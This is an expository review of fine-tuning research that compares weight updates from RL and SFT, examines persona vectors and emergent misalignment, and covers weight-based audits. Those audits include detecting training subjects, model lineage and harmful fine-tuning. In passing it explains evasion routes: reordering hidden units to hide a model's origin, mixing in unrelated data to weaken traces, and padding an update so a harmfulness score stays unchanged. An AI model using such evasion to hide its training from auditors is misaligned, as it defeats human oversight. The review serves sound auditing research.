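The first gate uses the small-move formula from earlier, KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ. If a step changes the outputs by a KL of at most K, and every direction it uses has a sensitivity of at least μ, the step's length is at most about √(2K/μ). RL methods without an explicit KL penalty still limit each step by clipping the probability ratio between the new model and the old one.

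For the second gate, they cite a limit on how far a weight update can turn a matrix's top k singular directions:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

The sine of the angle by which an update turns the top singular directions is at most the update's spectral norm divided by the gap between two neighboring singular values of the starting matrix. If the spectral norm is 0.01 and the gap is 0.5, the directions can turn by at most 1.1 degrees. If the gap is 0.005, the upper limit on the sine is 2, which doesn't restrict the rotation because a sine never exceeds 1.

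These limits apply to any small update, including one from SFT. They don't imply that an update avoids the principal directions, since an update entirely along those directions could satisfy both limits. The steering in the second gate is therefore a hypothesis, despite the word "provably" in the paper's full title.

The measurements are consistent with it. Shen and colleagues found that SFT turned the main singular directions of Qwen3-8B much more than RL did, by above 10 degrees compared with below 0.5 degrees in a representative layer. But shorter updates also turn these directions less, as the formula shows. Comparisons with random updates of the same length, like those Turkoglu and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of direction from that of length.

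Zhu and colleagues also looked at "principal weights", the largest entries in a matrix rebuilt from only its strongest singular directions. RL changed these less often than expected by chance. These weights are probably larger than average in the original matrix too, so rounding would hide more of their changes. When they removed the smallest weights from the principal group, the overlap with RL's changes fell further. Rounding would also produce this result, because the remaining weights were larger. Comparing principal weights with other weights of equal size would better test whether rounding explains the pattern.

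Zhu and colleagues got more direct evidence by restricting which weights RL could change. When RL could change only the top half of weights by this measure, the model's outputs moved away from the starting model's more slowly than when it could change only the other half. Allowing RL to change only small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, gave results close to ordinary RL. These results show that the choice of weights affects learning. But if the model computes in bf16, small changes to large weights don't affect its outputs until they cross a rounding boundary, so rounding could also have slowed the run restricted to the top half.

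They also tried PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts its two thin matrices from the principal directions. It gave no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. But PiSSA's matrices start with larger values, so the same step in one of them can change their product more. This could explain the collapse without any conflict between RL and the principal directions.

### Different losses from the same starting model

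Comparing the directions of complete updates avoids the problem of counting rounded changes. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several losses, using LoRA on the attention matrices. The offline methods used a fixed set of math answers written by a stronger model. All runs in the main comparison used the same random seed.

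| Method | Training signal | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Only the correct answers | 0.98 |
| RIFT | All answers, weighted by reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Each answer's reward relative to others for the same question | 0.74 |
| DFT | All answers, with each token weighted by the model's own probability for it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | Rewards for answers the model writes during training | 0.03 |

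Removing or reweighting wrong answers barely changed the update's direction. DFT differs from SFT only in multiplying the loss by one factor, yet it changed the update's direction more than offline GRPO did. Online GRPO's update was nearly perpendicular to SFT's. Nikolich and colleagues attribute this to on-policy sampling, since offline GRPO uses similar relative rewards.

The high cosines depend partly on the shared seed. When the researchers ran SFT twice with different seeds, the cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The seed sets LoRA's initial random matrix, which largely determines which input directions an update can use. Across seeds, the cosine was 0.07 for the strongest input directions and 0.99 for the strongest output directions. There was no loss barrier along the straight line between the two updates.

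The output directions are therefore a safer basis for comparing losses. Their cosines averaged 0.97 to 0.98 among SFT, RFT and RIFT, and 0.11 between those methods and DPO. This supports the claim that DPO moves the model differently, but the loss may not be the reason, because DPO also used a tenth of the others' learning rate and about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 answers. Changing SFT's learning rate tenfold lowered the cosine between the resulting SFT updates to about 0.55, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain a cosine of 0.06.

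The online result is harder to interpret because the updates from online GRPO and DAPO, a close relative, had a cosine of −0.16. If similar on-policy methods move the model in different directions, an update perpendicular to the SFT update doesn't identify a distinctive RL direction. The online GRPO update was also only about a tenth as long as the SFT update, and the paper gives conflicting figures for its learning rate.

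Online GRPO also changed the model's measured ability very little. The model scored 94.0% on GSM8K before online GRPO and 93.7% after, while SFT lowered its score to 87.6%. On AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems, online GRPO raised the score from 16.7% to 20.0%, a gain of one problem. These results show that the online update did little damage, but they are weak evidence about the direction of a successful RL update.

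### Merging RL-trained models

One might expect RL-trained models to combine well, since fewer of their changes overlap. Wu and colleagues found that they often combine badly. They compared the updates of RL models trained from the same base and found that those in each layer were nearly perpendicular. They then averaged the weights of several pairs of models:

| Pair | Test | Parents' accuracy | Accuracy after averaging |
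|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RL | GSM8K | 87.3% and 90.8% | 82.4% |
| 7B, RL | MATH | 72.5% and 80.1% | 63.0% |
| 7B, SFT | GSM8K | 86.8% and 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 7B, SFT | MATH | 71.5% and 45.5% | 71.9% |
| 1.5B, RL | GSM8K | 58.6% and 67.2% | 55.6% |
| 1.5B, RL | MATH | 52.8% and 67.5% | 47.3% |
| 1.5B, SFT | GSM8K | 60.1% and 76.6% | 70.1% |
| 1.5B, SFT | MATH | 40.8% and 57.2% | 45.3% |

Merging the 7B SFT models improved performance, but merging the two 1.5B SFT models produced a model that scored below their average on MATH, so SFT doesn't guarantee a good merge either.

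Wu and colleagues argue that RL runs find fragile "shortcuts" in different directions, but a simpler geometric effect could explain some of the performance lost when the models are averaged. Averaging keeps identical updates at full strength but keeps only half of each update when the two are perpendicular, so the merged model should lose part of what each original model gained.

That effect doesn't explain why the merged 7B RL model did worse than its starting model, which scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. If the updates are perpendicular and equally long, their average is closer to the starting model than either parent is. Either something must go wrong between the starting model and the parents, or the merged model must lose points for presenting its answers differently.

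The test scores in the same study may be unreliable. The RL-trained model DeepCoder scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, which has much easier problems. A real difference in mathematical ability probably doesn't explain those scores. The scoring program may have failed to recognize many correct answers, and merging could make such failures more or less common.

Wu and colleagues also propose a method for repairing the merge. Where two updates have opposite signs, it keeps the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. It also drops some of the smaller changes at random and enlarges the rest. This raised the merged 7B RL model to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, much better than averaging but below both of the models that were merged.

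### Objective, data, step size or number format?

Most of the exact zeros come from the number format, since they largely disappear with 32-bit training. Step size then determines how many changes are large enough to survive rounding. SFT can also leave many weights unchanged, sometimes more than RL does. In the checkpoints Wu and colleagues examined, an SFT model called MiniMath kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while an RL model trained with a method called GPG kept 46.5%.

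Shen and colleagues report the training settings behind their comparison, so we can check how much step size might explain. Besides SFT and RL, they tested on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher supplies a probability for each token. The RL and distillation runs started from the finished SFT model:

| Method | Peak learning rate | Training steps | Weights unchanged |
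|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.00001 | 5,375 | 8.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.000001 | 299 | 51.6% |
| RL | 0.000001 | 1,023 | 77.2% |

If weights near 0.02 took random steps at the SFT run's learning rates, about 10% of them would end up unchanged, close to the measured 8.1%. The same estimate for RL is less certain because each listed step may contain several weight updates. The estimate is 95% with one update per step and 37% with 16, the number the batch sizes suggest. The measured 77.2% lies between the two. Step size and training length could therefore produce a gap about as large as the measured one between SFT and RL, even if the objectives had no effect.

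Distillation and RL make a better comparison, because they shared a starting model, training prompts and learning rate. Distillation changed more weights and moved the model substantially further in fewer steps, so its steps must have pointed in similar directions more often. This is probably because the teacher gives a separate signal for every token, while RL gives one reward for a whole answer. The batch sizes also differed, but this comparison is the clearest evidence that the training signal itself affects how far a model moves.

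The source of the answers probably has an effect too. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT on its own correct answers, 91.2% of its weights stayed unchanged. By contrast, DPO changed more than 90% of the weights in models that had not first trained on similar answers. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from an RL run only reduced the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%. These comparisons suggest that the data source explains the difference better than an explicit penalty does, but some rely on released models whose exact settings weren't available.

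Shen and colleagues tested the effect of the data source more directly by distilling on answers that did not come from the current student. The model moved only modestly further, and the spread of its update across singular directions barely changed. Adding the RL objective did change that spread once the distillation signal became weak. On-policy data alone therefore doesn't determine how an update is spread across those directions.

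The evidence points to number format and step size as the main causes of the difference in how many weights stay unchanged, with smaller and less certain contributions from the data and the objective. It doesn't support a similar ranking of causes for differences in direction. Ranking those would require SFT and RL runs with the same starting model, learning rate, number of updates and 32-bit precision, repeated with several seeds and with training answers from both the model and an outside source.

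## What do shifts in a model's activations show?

Activation shifts can reveal the subject of a model's fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, and they often grow as the trained behavior gets stronger. They are weaker evidence about what causes the behavior. Results can also depend on the layer, prompts and direction the researcher chooses.

### Subtracting activations

For a text x, the shift at a given layer and token position is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the starting model's:

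δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_start(x)

Most studies take h from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates by adding its output. Averaging δ over many texts gives the mean shift.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. One prompt shifts them by (3, 1, 1) and another by (1, 1, 3), so the mean shift is (2, 1, 2), with a length of 3. To find how far the model moved along a chosen direction v = (0, 3, 4), we take the dot product and divide by the length of v:

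(2×0 + 1×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.2

The activations shifted by 1.4 on one prompt and 3.0 on the other, more than twice as far, but the average doesn't show this difference. If they had shifted by 3 along v on half the prompts and by −3 on the other half, the average would be zero even though the activations had changed on every prompt.

A projection of 2.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how much activations normally vary along v. If the standard deviation along v is 0.5, the shift is 4.4 standard deviations. The length of a shift also needs to be compared with normal variation. In the toy network of *RL's Razor*, length predicted forgetting much less accurately than KL divergence did.

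Cruder measures can miss most of a shift. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) recorded only whether each MLP neuron was active while general and medical models read medical articles. They compared the resulting patterns by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The patterns for a starting model and its fine-tuned versions differed little, but a neuron whose activation drops from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged. Edit distance can also hide differences in which neurons are active. The patterns 010101… and 101010… differ at every neuron, but two edits turn one into the other. The small distances are therefore weak evidence that the same neurons stayed active.

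The measured shift also depends on which model wrote the text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) gave replies from differently trained models to one fixed model, then measured the fixed model's activations along several trait directions. Replies from models trained by imitation produced large shifts, while replies from models trained with online RL or with guidance from reference labels stayed within about 0.3 of the baseline on every trait. Because the same model processed every reply, these figures describe changes in the replies. Testing whether training changed how a model processes text requires running the model from before training and the one from after it on the same text.

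### Directions for character traits

Much of this work studies emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that Betley and colleagues found in 2025 after training models on narrow sets of bad examples. The effect can depend on the prompt's format. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. Its average harmlessness score on a prompt about feeling bored fell from 100 to 83, but on a JSON version of the same prompt it stayed at 99.98.

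A persona vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a trait such as dishonesty. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, describes the standard recipe. A researcher gives the model opposite instructions, one to show the trait and one not to, and collects its answers to the same kinds of questions. The vector for a layer is

v = average activation over answers with the trait − average activation over answers without it

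with each answer's activations first averaged over its tokens. If the two averages are (1, 4, 6) and (1, 1, 2), the vector is (0, 3, 4), the direction in the example above. Subtraction keeps anything that differs between the two sets of answers, so the vector can also include differences in tone or length.

The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), that paper reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifts a model along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. *Persona Vectors* also proposed predicting the shift before training by running the training examples through the starting model, projecting their activations onto the vector, and flagging datasets that score high. This should work if supervised training makes a model's later answers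 resemble the examples.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested both ideas on data that is false but contains nothing harmful. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest level to more than 60% after training on the worst.

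Each model then answered 50 neutral questions, and the researchers projected its activations onto eight persona vectors. The more wrong the training answers were, the more the activations shifted, with the largest shifts for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The same three traits also rose with wrongness in the training data before any training. But because several traits rose together, a correlation with any one of them doesn't show that its vector captures the change that matters.

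### When the prediction fails

A second experiment separated falsehood from misalignment. For each of 12 facts about recent events and similar subjects, the researchers wrote two datasets that taught the same false version. They produced the first by telling a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a coherent world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

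The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, which would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the two datasets were equally harmful. Yet the two had similar projections on all eight persona vectors. Both scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors could distinguish false data from true data but not predict how much harm the false data would do. The vectors still did better than ordinary content filters, which flagged at most 2.2% of the false data.

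The prediction made before training failed, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of model would have looked alike along the same vectors after training.

A different direction did separate the models after training. The researchers used a truthfulness probe, which scores statements by projecting their activations onto a direction learned from true and false examples. They measured how much higher the fine-tuned model's activations scored for the true fact than for the false one. Among models trained on the first kind of dataset, this gap correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. With about a dozen facts, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

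Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model becomes misaligned when it asserts something it still represents as false. The probe results from their first experiment make this less certain. As the training answers became more wrong, misalignment rose, but the probe distinguished true answers from trained falsehoods less well. In the second experiment, misalignment rose as the probe distinguished them better. The researchers point out that the models in the first experiment still preferred the true answers on multiple-choice questions, but with the probe alone, the warning sign of misalignment would have been opposite in the two experiments.

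### Does a shift carry over to other prompts?

If training shifted activations by the same amount on every prompt, we could measure the shift on the training prompts and know it for all others. Zhang and colleagues tested how uniform the shift is, using two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded activations on each prompt before the model wrote anything, and compared the shifts on training prompts with those on either 320 harmful requests or 1,414 ordinary questions.

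They first found the main directions in which the training shifts varied, then rebuilt each new prompt's shift from the average training shift and up to 128 of these directions. With all 128, the rebuilt and real shifts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt.

This result is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds, because the method fits 128 coefficients to the same shift it rebuilds. If the training shifts span a plane, the method can perfectly rebuild any shift in that plane, even one that points opposite to their average. The result does show that activations on training and test prompts shift within much the same set of directions. But activations vary mainly along a few directions anyway, so shifts from an unrelated fine-tune would be a useful comparison.

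In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues used only the average shift on training prompts. They added a multiple of it to the starting model's activations on each new prompt, and checked whether this brought them closer to the fine-tuned model's. It did at layer 32, halfway through the model, but there were exceptions at layer 64, the last layer. The average shift on training prompts therefore helps predict the shift on other prompts. But a small enough multiple brings the activations closer even when the two shifts agree only weakly in direction, so the test doesn't establish that the prediction is accurate.

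Some of the remaining variation depends on how similar the prompts were to begin with. New prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also had shifts that were easier to rebuild. The table gives the share of the variation in rebuilding quality that this overlap accounted for, averaged over three combinations of model and data:

| | Last token of the prompt | Average over the prompt |
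|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 | 84% | 25% |
| Layer 64 | 26% | 18% |

Overlap with random directions accounted for between 1% and 9%. The relationship is therefore real in these models, but it would have looked weak if measured only at layer 64 or only as an average over the whole prompt. All the models in this test came from one family and were fine-tuned with LoRA.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

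Persona vectors can detect only traits that someone thought to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, started with the shift and tried to work out what it meant. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models: 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on bad advice that led to emergent misalignment, six had been trained to play a game about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

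The method averages the shift at a middle layer over 10,000 pieces of web text, separately for each of the first five tokens. To interpret an average shift, the method inserts it, suitably scaled, into a prompt with a pattern of repeated words and records which tokens the model predicts next. It also adds the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests.

For the cat model, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the type of model. When the researchers added the shift to the financial model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by giving investment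 advice.

To find out how useful this is, they gave the results to an investigator program built on GPT-5, which could also send questions to both models. Another program graded its account of the training from 1 to 5:

| Information given to the investigator | Identified the broad subject or aim (grade 2 or more) | Identified specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
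| Activation results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No activation results and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The shift helped far more than 45 extra questions did. But a grade of 2 required little. For a misaligned model, it was enough to identify either the subject of the training or the fact that the advice was bad.

Minder and colleagues think that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its error by making baking words more likely everywhere, even at the start of a web page about something else. To test this, they ran the starting and fine-tuned models together and replaced only the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the mean shift with the starting model's component. This made predictions on the training documents worse in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on web text, as the overfitting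 explanation implies. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions on web text got slightly worse, but by about as much as when they replaced the component along other directions.

Broader training leaves much weaker traces. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and training on a moderately broad subject left partial ones. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models, which safety researchers often use as test cases, may make detection look easier than it would be in practice.

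Mixing unrelated text into the training data also reduces the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents reduced them greatly, and with equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade was no longer above 2 for any model. With mixing, however, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, which probably explains part of the reduction in its traces.

Training may have changed a model even when no one can interpret the shift in its activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes some of the same researchers, compares the models' logits instead. At each position in a set of unrelated texts, the method finds the tokens whose logits training raised most, then counts how often each token appears across positions. It can therefore detect a word that became more likely but is still too unlikely for the model to write.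 The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated documents for each training document, and was more helpful to an investigator.

Comparisons between such methods also depend on the test cases. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that another method for comparing activations tied with the one from Minder and colleagues, both scoring perfectly on the secret-word models. The tie is weak evidence of how well either method works, because Minder and colleagues found that those models openly reveal their game in conversation.

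### Does the direction cause the behavior?

An activation measure can predict behavior without measuring any shift. Zhang and colleagues projected each test prompt's activations onto 150 random directions before the narrow training began. These projections accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in how harmless the model's answers were afterwards. Some prompts are more likely to draw out bad answers, and their activations differ from the start, so the projections can predict harmlessness even if none of the 150 directions plays a causal role.

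Steering tests causation more directly. A researcher adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that two research groups made models misaligned by adding a persona direction linked to misalignment, and suppressed the misalignment by subtracting it. The first result shows that moving the activations along this direction is enough to produce misalignment, and the second suggests that the misalignment depends on that movement.

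Neither result identifies the direction uniquely. In the three-number example, v and the mean shift have a cosine of 0.73, so pushing the activations 10 units along v also moves them 7.3 units along the mean shift. Steering with v would therefore work even if only the mean shift mattered. The same caution applies to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), where vectors from early in the pretraining of an OLMo model still steered the finished assistant. This is good evidence that similar directions exist long before fine-tuning, which could then move a model along them. Successful steering doesn't show that the directions stayed the same, and the study found that they kept changing before they settled.

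Steering can also fail to reproduce what training does. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models on unsafe medical advice and measured how much unsafe behavior spread to other subjects. It spread more readily when they trained only the first three layers than when they trained only the last three. The slope relating unsafe do-it-yourself answers to unsafe medical answers was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three, on a transformed scale that makes the relationship roughly linear.

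They then steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with directions taken from a model trained to be unsafe. Steering at middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, while steering at early or late layers often had little effect. The slope didn't fall with depth as it had in training. So a direction that controls a behavior at one layer doesn't reliably predict where training would produce that behavior or how far it would spread.

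Minder and colleagues' replacement test comes closer to what we want to know, because it undoes only the change that training made along one direction. They measured its effect on how well models predict text. Running it on misaligned models and counting their harmful answers would show how much of the harmful behavior depends on the shift.

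## What can the weight change alone reveal about training?

A weight change is usually strong evidence of which model a developer started from and can be good evidence of the training data, but it is much weaker evidence of how the trained model behaves. The two model files are rarely enough to interpret the change, because nearly every method that works compares it with the weights of other models with known training histories.

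An audit based on weights doesn't depend on prompts, so the auditor can't miss a change by asking the wrong questions.

### Which model did training start from?

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has a field where developers can name the base model they used. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the field is optional, nobody verifies it, and more than 60% of the models on the site document no parent model.

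The simplest check is the cosine similarity between two models' full weights. An ordinary fine-tune usually scores close to 1 against its starting model, while a separately trained model scores near zero. Long continued pretraining can lower a descendant's score a lot. The Qwen2.5 math and code specialists described earlier scored only 0.20 to 0.60 against their bases, though with so many weights even 0.20 is far above chance.

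In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf ran this check before measuring any pair, and all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models scored at least 0.99. The supervised version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main published base. The Allen Institute had run the last part of mid-training three times and published each run as a branch. The supervised model had a cosine of 0.995 with the end of the third run and 0.991 with the other two. The model card describes those two as exploratory, so the third is the likely parent. The card doesn't explain the mismatch with the main base, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the developers.

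All three branches would pass a threshold of 0.99, but choosing the wrong one as the starting point would distort the measured change. For moves perpendicular to the starting weights, a cosine of 0.995 corresponds to a relative change of 10%, and 0.991 to 13.5%. If supervised training moved the model at right angles to the differences between branches, the exploratory branches are about √(13.5² − 10²) = 9% away from the parent. Subtracting one of them instead of the parent would give a displacement in which about 45% of the squared length did not come from supervised training.

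A cosine of 0.99 across a billion weights can't arise by chance, but a low cosine doesn't rule out common ancestry. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder its hidden units, as Wang did, and bring the cosine close to zero without changing what the model computes.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) calls such rewriting "checkpoint laundering" and proposes a test that withstands it. The test compares structure specific to each checkpoint across the model's blocks, and uses unrelated models to decide how much similarity counts as evidence. The paper reports the test's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

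The test scored 1.0 on GPT-2 and a set of smaller networks, including descendants made by fine-tuning, pruning or rounding weights to fewer bits. It also separated these descendants from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's outputs without inheriting its weights. Laundering left the score unchanged, while other weight-based tests lost accuracy or failed. On ten public models, the test correctly identified three as related to LLaMA-2 and seven as unrelated. However, the score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two related models came first.

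### Merged models and LoRA adapters

We can work out how much each parent contributed to a merged model from its weights. Suppose someone merges 25% of fine-tune A from the toy example with 75% of fine-tune B. The result is (22.5, 9, −18.25), which is (2.5, −1, 1.75) away from the starting model. Because the shares add up to 1, this displacement is the weighted sum of the parents' displacements, 0.25 × (4, 2, 4) + 0.75 × (2, −2, 1). Regressing the merged model's displacement on those of A and B therefore recovers the shares.

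*modelDNA* does this with samples of the weights, so for a 7-billion-parameter model it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. For one merge whose recipe was public, it recovered the shares to within 0.011. For another, it recovered how the mixture varied from layer to layer, with a correlation of 0.999.

Developers often publish a LoRA adapter, which contains only the update. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, tested whether such an update identifies the model it belongs to. They used seven CLIP image models, or backbones, with the same architecture but different pretraining. They trained three adapters for each backbone on each of eight tasks, 168 in all, and compared their directions:

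| Pair of adapters | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Same backbone, same task | 0.424 |
| Same backbone, different tasks | 0.014 |
| Different backbones, same task | 0.0002 |

Each adapter changes 24 matrices with 768 rows and columns, or 14.2 million entries, so two random updates would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, positive or negative. Adapters from different backbones are therefore no more alike than chance, even when they learned the same task. Adapters from the same backbone are clearly related even when they learned different tasks, because their cosine of 0.014 is about 50 times the typical chance value.

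Kawamoto and colleagues explain this with the symmetries described earlier. Reordering the coordinates inside an attention head or flipping their signs doesn't change the output, so separate pretraining runs can end up with different arrangements. The same fine-tuning then changes different entries in each backbone. Runs from one backbone share an arrangement and begin with the same gradient, so their updates share a component. The mathematical result assumes that the arrangements are random and independent, which the symmetries alone don't guarantee, but the measured cosines fit the result well.

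The direction of an adapter's weight update can reveal its backbone. Picking the backbone whose reference adapters had the highest average cosine similarity with the adapter was correct for all 168 adapters, even when the references had learned other tasks. The update's length was less reliable. It also identified every backbone when the references had learned the same task, but was right only 26% of the time when they hadn't, compared with 14% for guessing.

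Proving that someone reused a particular adapter is much harder. Kawamoto and colleagues combined several adapters, compressed the result and tested whether it contained one they had registered. They could always distinguish mixtures that contained it from mixtures that simply left it out. But when they replaced it with an independently trained adapter for the same backbone and task, the best AUROC fell to 0.78. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the test detected only 52% of the mixtures that contained the registered adapter. The test could therefore mistake an adapter trained independently on similar data for a copy.

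### What was in the training data?

Some researchers train a second network to predict facts about a model from its weights. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this method on a large collection of image models to predict which classes of image were in each model's fine-tuning data. The collection is divided into groups, and the models in each group share a pretrained starting point.

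Their method multiplies a weight matrix W by a set of learned vectors U, called probes, and feeds the result into the second network. Writing W as the pretrained matrix plus the update gives

WU = W_pre U + ΔW U

where the first term is the same for every model in a group. Shin and colleagues drop that term and probe ΔW alone. They do the same for the products WᵀW and WWᵀ, whose changes during training are related to changes in the features a layer uses. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for four families of image model:

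| What the method probes | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 91.09 | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |
| Displacement from the pretrained model | 96.82 | 95.93 | 83.84 | 77.89 |
| Displacement from a learned reference | 97.33 | 96.51 | 85.24 | 79.11 |

For ResNet, subtracting the pretrained weights removed almost two-thirds of the errors. Subtraction adds no information here, because it takes the same constant away from every model in a group, so the gain must come from making the useful differences easier to learn. When fine-tuning moves the weights by only 2%, the change is small compared with the pretrained weights, and subtracting those weights leaves only the change.

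The learned reference begins as the average of the fine-tuned models and changes as the second network trains. Subtracting this average removes the movement that all the fine-tunes share, which was considerable in *Altair-Nidhogg*. In the toy example, the displacements of A and B from the starting model have a cosine of 0.44. Measured from their average, (23, 10, −17.5), the displacements are (1, 2, 1.5) and (−1, −2, −1.5). Two models always lie in opposite directions from their average, but in a large collection, subtracting the average leaves what distinguishes each model from the rest.

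The advantage is less convincing for some families than for others. On DINO, subtracting the pretrained weights made almost no difference, and a larger version of the raw-weight method reached 78.72%, only 0.4 points below the learned reference. On ResNet, by contrast, the larger raw-weight versions without extra kinds of probe reached at most 92.36%.

A learned reference doesn't need the pretrained weights, so it could help when a developer hasn't published them. But it has to be learned from many other fine-tunes of the same model whose training data is known.

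### Can weights show how much training was harmful?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ask how much of a model's training data taught it to comply with harmful requests. They train three sets of reference models from a trusted base model: one to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse them, and one on ordinary chat, math and code.

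They average the displacements in each set. The average for compliance is the harmful prototype, μ_C, and the midpoint between the other two averages is the non-harmful prototype, μ_N. For an unknown model, they find the combination of prototypes that comes closest to its displacement:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with neither coefficient below zero

The score is then

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Let A's displacement, (4, 2, 4), be the harmful prototype and B's, (2, −2, 1), the non-harmful one. An unknown displacement of (5, 1, 4.5) is one harmful prototype plus half a non-harmful one, so its score is 1/1.5 = 0.67. Doubling the displacement leaves the score at 0.67.

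Bao and colleagues tested the score on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 19 mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, from 0% to 100% harmful, with ten runs per mixture. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the score ranged from 0.986 to 0.992. The score varied more from run to run when the harmful share was very low.

The most informative control used pairs of runs with the same prompts, order and random seed. Only the answers to harmful requests differed, with one run trained to comply and the other to refuse. As the share of harmful prompts grew, scores rose in the compliance runs, but in the refusal runs they stayed much lower and generally fell. The score therefore depends on how the model learned to answer harmful requests, not merely on their presence in the data.

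Another control is less conclusive than Bao and colleagues suggest. They varied the size of the dataset and found that the harmful share accounted for 92% to 97% of the variation in the score, while the number of harmful examples accounted for 61% to 76%. They conclude that the score tracks the composition of the data more than the model's total exposure to harmful examples. But every run had 1,600 presentations (100 steps with 16 examples each), so a harmful share of 20% meant about 320 harmful presentations whether the dataset contained ten different harmful examples or forty. The experiment separates the share from the number of distinct harmful examples, but not from total exposure.

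TRACE, the auditing method built on this score, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 in four settings, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for the length of the update alone. TRACE did worst when the test data most resembled the reference data and best when the harmful examples came from a different dataset. This is the opposite of what one would expect, so small differences between the settings probably mean little. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, since PEFTGuard, a supervised method, scored 0.15 on the matched pairs and would have scored 0.85 with its output reversed.

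The runs were also much simpler than ordinary post-training. Most used LoRA on a hundred examples, repeated about 16 times. The ordering held with full fine-tuning and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. More attacks also tended to succeed against models with higher scores. But a released assistant has usually been trained on many kinds of data that neither prototype represents.

The score does not indicate when this happens. In the toy example, (5, 2, −6) is perpendicular to both prototypes. Adding ten times this vector to the unknown displacement gives (55, 21, −55.5). The new displacement still scores 0.67, although the prototypes account for less than 1% of its squared length. An auditor should therefore report how much of the displacement the prototypes explain alongside the score.

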